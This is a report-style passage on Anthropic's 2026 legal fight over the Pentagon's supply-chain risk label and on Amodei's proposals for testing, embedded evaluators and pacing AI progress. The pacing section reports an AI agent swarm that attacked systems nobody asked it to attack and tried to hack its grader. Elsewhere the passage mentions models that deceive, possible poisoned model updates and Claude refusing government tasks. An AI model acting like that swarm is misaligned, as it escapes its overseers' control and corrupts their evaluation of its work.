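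Amodei's answer fits the court record, according to which Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or directly observe how it uses the model. Anthropic therefore could not check for itself whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits. If a person approved the Minab strike, neither limit covered it. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. Many people share that work, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not specify how carefully each of them must check the machine's suggestions.

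### Could the Pentagon rely on Anthropic?

The government's argument begins with the Pentagon's dependence on one AI supplier. In May, Michael said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that this would "never again" happen, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Getting a model into classified systems is slow, so a military that loses its only model during an operation cannot quickly switch to another.

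Officials could point to three incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At a meeting on 4 December 2025, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would hear it as a requirement to ask permission.

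In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the appeals court's opinion, adds that media reports in the case file describe Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

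Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the general argument of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. Thayer grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but sees a danger in the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a supplier of something essential keeps control over its lawful uses. This uncertainty can exist even if no one at Anthropic plans sabotage.

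Anthropic said the health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that it worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use an Anthropic executive had questioned.

Anthropic's technical answer was stronger. The two limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it to the military. To change Claude, it must train a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone deploys it. The government gave way on this point during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

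That fear has some basis, since tests can miss hidden behaviour. But any AI company could hide something in a new model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The remaining issue was whether the government could trust Anthropic, and the Pentagon had given the company its clearance while both limits were in force.

The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic if it no longer trusted the company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar argument to the appeals court in May, saying the government need not buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs. The government replied that Claude would still reach the military inside other contractors' products.

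This reply is a good argument for keeping Claude out of military systems, however it gets there. But it doesn't justify Hegseth's ban on all commerce between military contractors and Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. It also doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

Officials also kept working with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed Mythos, the company's new model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it.

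### Why did two courts disagree?

Hegseth used two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic went before Lin in San Francisco to challenge the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which began as a 2010 provision on military technology. It challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole authority to review such decisions.

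Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks, which differ from a supplier openly stating its terms and refusing to change them. She wrote that such a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

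Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to find that no less intrusive measure would work and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He named none in his letters to the committees. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. His four-page memo is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

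Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. On 26 March she had temporarily blocked the designation, Hegseth's ban and Trump's order to the agencies, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

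The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

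On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

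In the majority's view, Anthropic trains its preferences into every version of Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The majority therefore thought it did not matter much that Anthropic has no kill switch for a model already in use. It reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions because it cannot work with systems "trapped in amber". The majority also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It held that any fault in the notice was harmless because Anthropic later saw the Pentagon's reasons, answered them and lost again when Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

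Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must mean something subversive and deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also asked what would happen to Anthropic's replacement, which would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

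The ruling also has critics outside the court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

The majority's reading is broad, because every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

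The courts' readings of the two laws are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. Their free speech rulings conflict, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

The courts ruled differently partly because Lin had to rule on Trump's and Hegseth's posts about "nut jobs" and "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's criticism or his refusal, since he refused the clause and criticised it publicly on the same day. The government can fairly say that he had campaigned on AI safety for years and that it acted only when he turned down the contract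 term. Lin's best evidence is Michael's claim in a memo that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", because it is hard to see why press coverage would make a model more dangerous.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

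The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Its appeal against her March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those its contractors run. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can use Claude and military contractors can do other business with Anthropic.

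## What happened when he called for binding rules and a slower pace?

In Paris, Amodei had stopped pressing for mandatory tests without saying why. He gave his reasons on 10 June 2026, when he called for binding rules again in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He had seen this with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, those that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list.

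This explains his position in 2025 better than his position in 2023, when he told the Senate to require tests even though he thought the science of testing was in its infancy.

### Inspecting AI like aircraft

By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers of AI were clear. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through hacking. He expected biological dangers to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after.

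He modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

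Amodei wanted to go further than President Trump's executive order, which had left testing voluntary, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic published economic proposals at the same time, including wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job.

The aircraft comparison is a good guide to who should do the checking, but it is less useful for judging how good the checks would be. Inspectors know fairly well what makes a plane crash, whereas Amodei had said at Bletchley Park that developers cannot predict which new skills a model will have. His old worry that rules would miss the real dangers still applies, and he was now betting that enough of the dangers had become visible. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher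 measures.

In part of the essay, Amodei followed up on the Pentagon dispute by asking for new laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He wanted to close the loophole that lets government agencies buy data Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He also wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and make any military use of them accountable to courts and other legitimate authorities. He accepted that democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies.

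### The June order

On 12 June, two days after the essay appeared, the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

The government had used an export control to take frontier models off the market. This resembled what Amodei had asked for, but an export control governs who outside the country may have a product, while he wanted a power over whether anyone may have it, which would protect Americans too. He also wanted an outside test to come before any ban and a short list of risks that could justify one, and export controls require neither.

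The episode supports his argument for writing the power into law, because a government without a testing law still found a way to stop two models. But it also gave Anthropic reason to fear this administration having strong powers. The administration was defending the supply-chain risk designation in court that month.

### "We must slow the pace"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing and said it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

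One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading its work. The swarm injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

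The incident is better evidence for the misbehaviour than for his timetable of 6 to 12 months, which assumes that capabilities keep accelerating while alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) hardly improves.

Campaigners had proposed a pause as early as 2023. Amodei wrote that it made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. Studying alignment on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

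His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outside safety reviewers with employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks already have supervisors who work in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
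3. The United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China, while keeping chip export controls in place.

The other steps depend on the embedded evaluators, because no company or country will slow down for long on a rival's word.

According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a post in an industry newsletter, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella backed the idea within hours, while Jensen Huang dissented. Washington then called it a hoax. Amodei was used to this kind of response, and had noted in the essay that his warnings brought accusations of hype, regulatory capture and "doomerism", the belief that AI is likely to end in catastrophe.

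Yet the White House also moved partway toward his position. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Anthropic works with embedded evaluators, and he wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps across the industry." He went on to ask Congress to require such steps, which would go further than advocating them.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked who should set the pace, and whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

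Self-policing fairly describes only Amodei's first step, and even there he wanted governments to make other companies follow. Karpf's point about the race is harder to answer, because if every company slows down together, the leading company keeps its lead. Amodei presented it as an advantage that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

### Five principles for a law

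On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for Congress, where Democrats were about to take control. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

The first principle would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, instead of waiting until its release. An unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it or if it behaves badly inside the company.

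Under the principle of testing and auditing, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block internal training as well as releases. In June Amodei had asked only for a power over deployment. Anthropic has meanwhile paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the pause delayed some launches. However, Anthropic itself decides when the classifiers are good enough, a decision the law would give to someone else.

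Embedded evaluators, the third principle, had already begun work at Anthropic by then.

The fourth, and the most unusual of the five, is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

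If each model has to help build its successor, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. Either rule would make little difference to a company that needs a year for each generation. The longer wait would slow a company whose models could produce their successors in a few weeks, which is the situation Amodei fears. But a waiting period does not limit how much more capable each new model is, and older models can continue the research in the meantime. The rule's effect would also depend heavily on who decides that a model is "significantly" more capable.

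The last principle, pacing the frontier, would set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the "if-then" policy that Amodei described at Bletchley Park, except that the company could no longer rewrite it.

The closest Anthropic has come to slowing down voluntarily is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety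 and security, with more than 100 to follow, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei noted, so six weeks is a large part of a lead. But Anthropic can cancel any of the steps at any time, and Amodei describes them as experiments.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice, but slowing down requires more, and competitors had other priorities. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini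 model.

### Too much, or not enough?

Many on the right objected to the rules themselves. David Sacks, who had led the accusations of regulatory capture in 2025, warned that a proposed computing threshold for AI safeguards could burden small companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The trends Amodei described to the Senate in 2023 give this warning some support, since a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will cover smaller ones later unless someone raises it. The rule Amodei proposed in November, which would cover only companies near the frontier, would largely avoid this problem.

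Others think he asks for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the pause that Amodei calls "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also argues for a pause in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

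Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two men disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down, but he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too or export controls widened the gap. He wants tighter controls, but he gave international agreement only a small place in the November essay.

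Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job, but hardly argues for it. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, so the complaint challenges a central part of his argument.

By early December his position had shifted slightly. EconoTimes reported that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, although he still opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

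### The leaked draft

Between the two pacing essays, Anthropic seriously damaged its own campaign. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, which had long had a reputation for promoting safety, as "on the defensive".

The draft would have made blocking a model difficult. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official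 could suspend a model.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version much weaker. It would let outside evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that judges would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

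State laws were another point of contention. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic had urged Congress in June not to block them without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's draft would have overridden the main parts of SB 53 and of similar laws in New York and Illinois. Amodei said Anthropic had helped to pass all three laws. The FRONTIER Act would override them too, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

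Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated research. The court requirement is also easier to defend after the Pentagon dispute and the June order, which gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Hashim thought the draft came from that concern, and that Anthropic had put protecting itself ahead of controlling dangerous models. An "imminent" danger may also leave little time for a court case.

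The draft contradicted Amodei's essays on several points. In June he had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft let them vouch for themselves. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by calling the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promising to revise it. Six weeks later Amodei called for licensed testers and a power to block training. He also wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

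He gave his own account on 7 December. EconoTimes reports that he said some congressional offices had asked for wording that reflected Anthropic's approach, and that his staff had gone beyond their task by writing a complete document. He conceded that its language on state laws was too broad and said he had not read it.

That is believable, since the draft differs so much from what he published before and after it. It is also a serious lapse, because he had been telling governments for months that AI legislation was urgent while his company gave Congress a text that would have weakened it and that he had not checked. His admission about state laws does not explain the self-certified evaluators or the high bar for blocking a model. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed and said he would personally join its lobbying in Washington and the states in the coming months.
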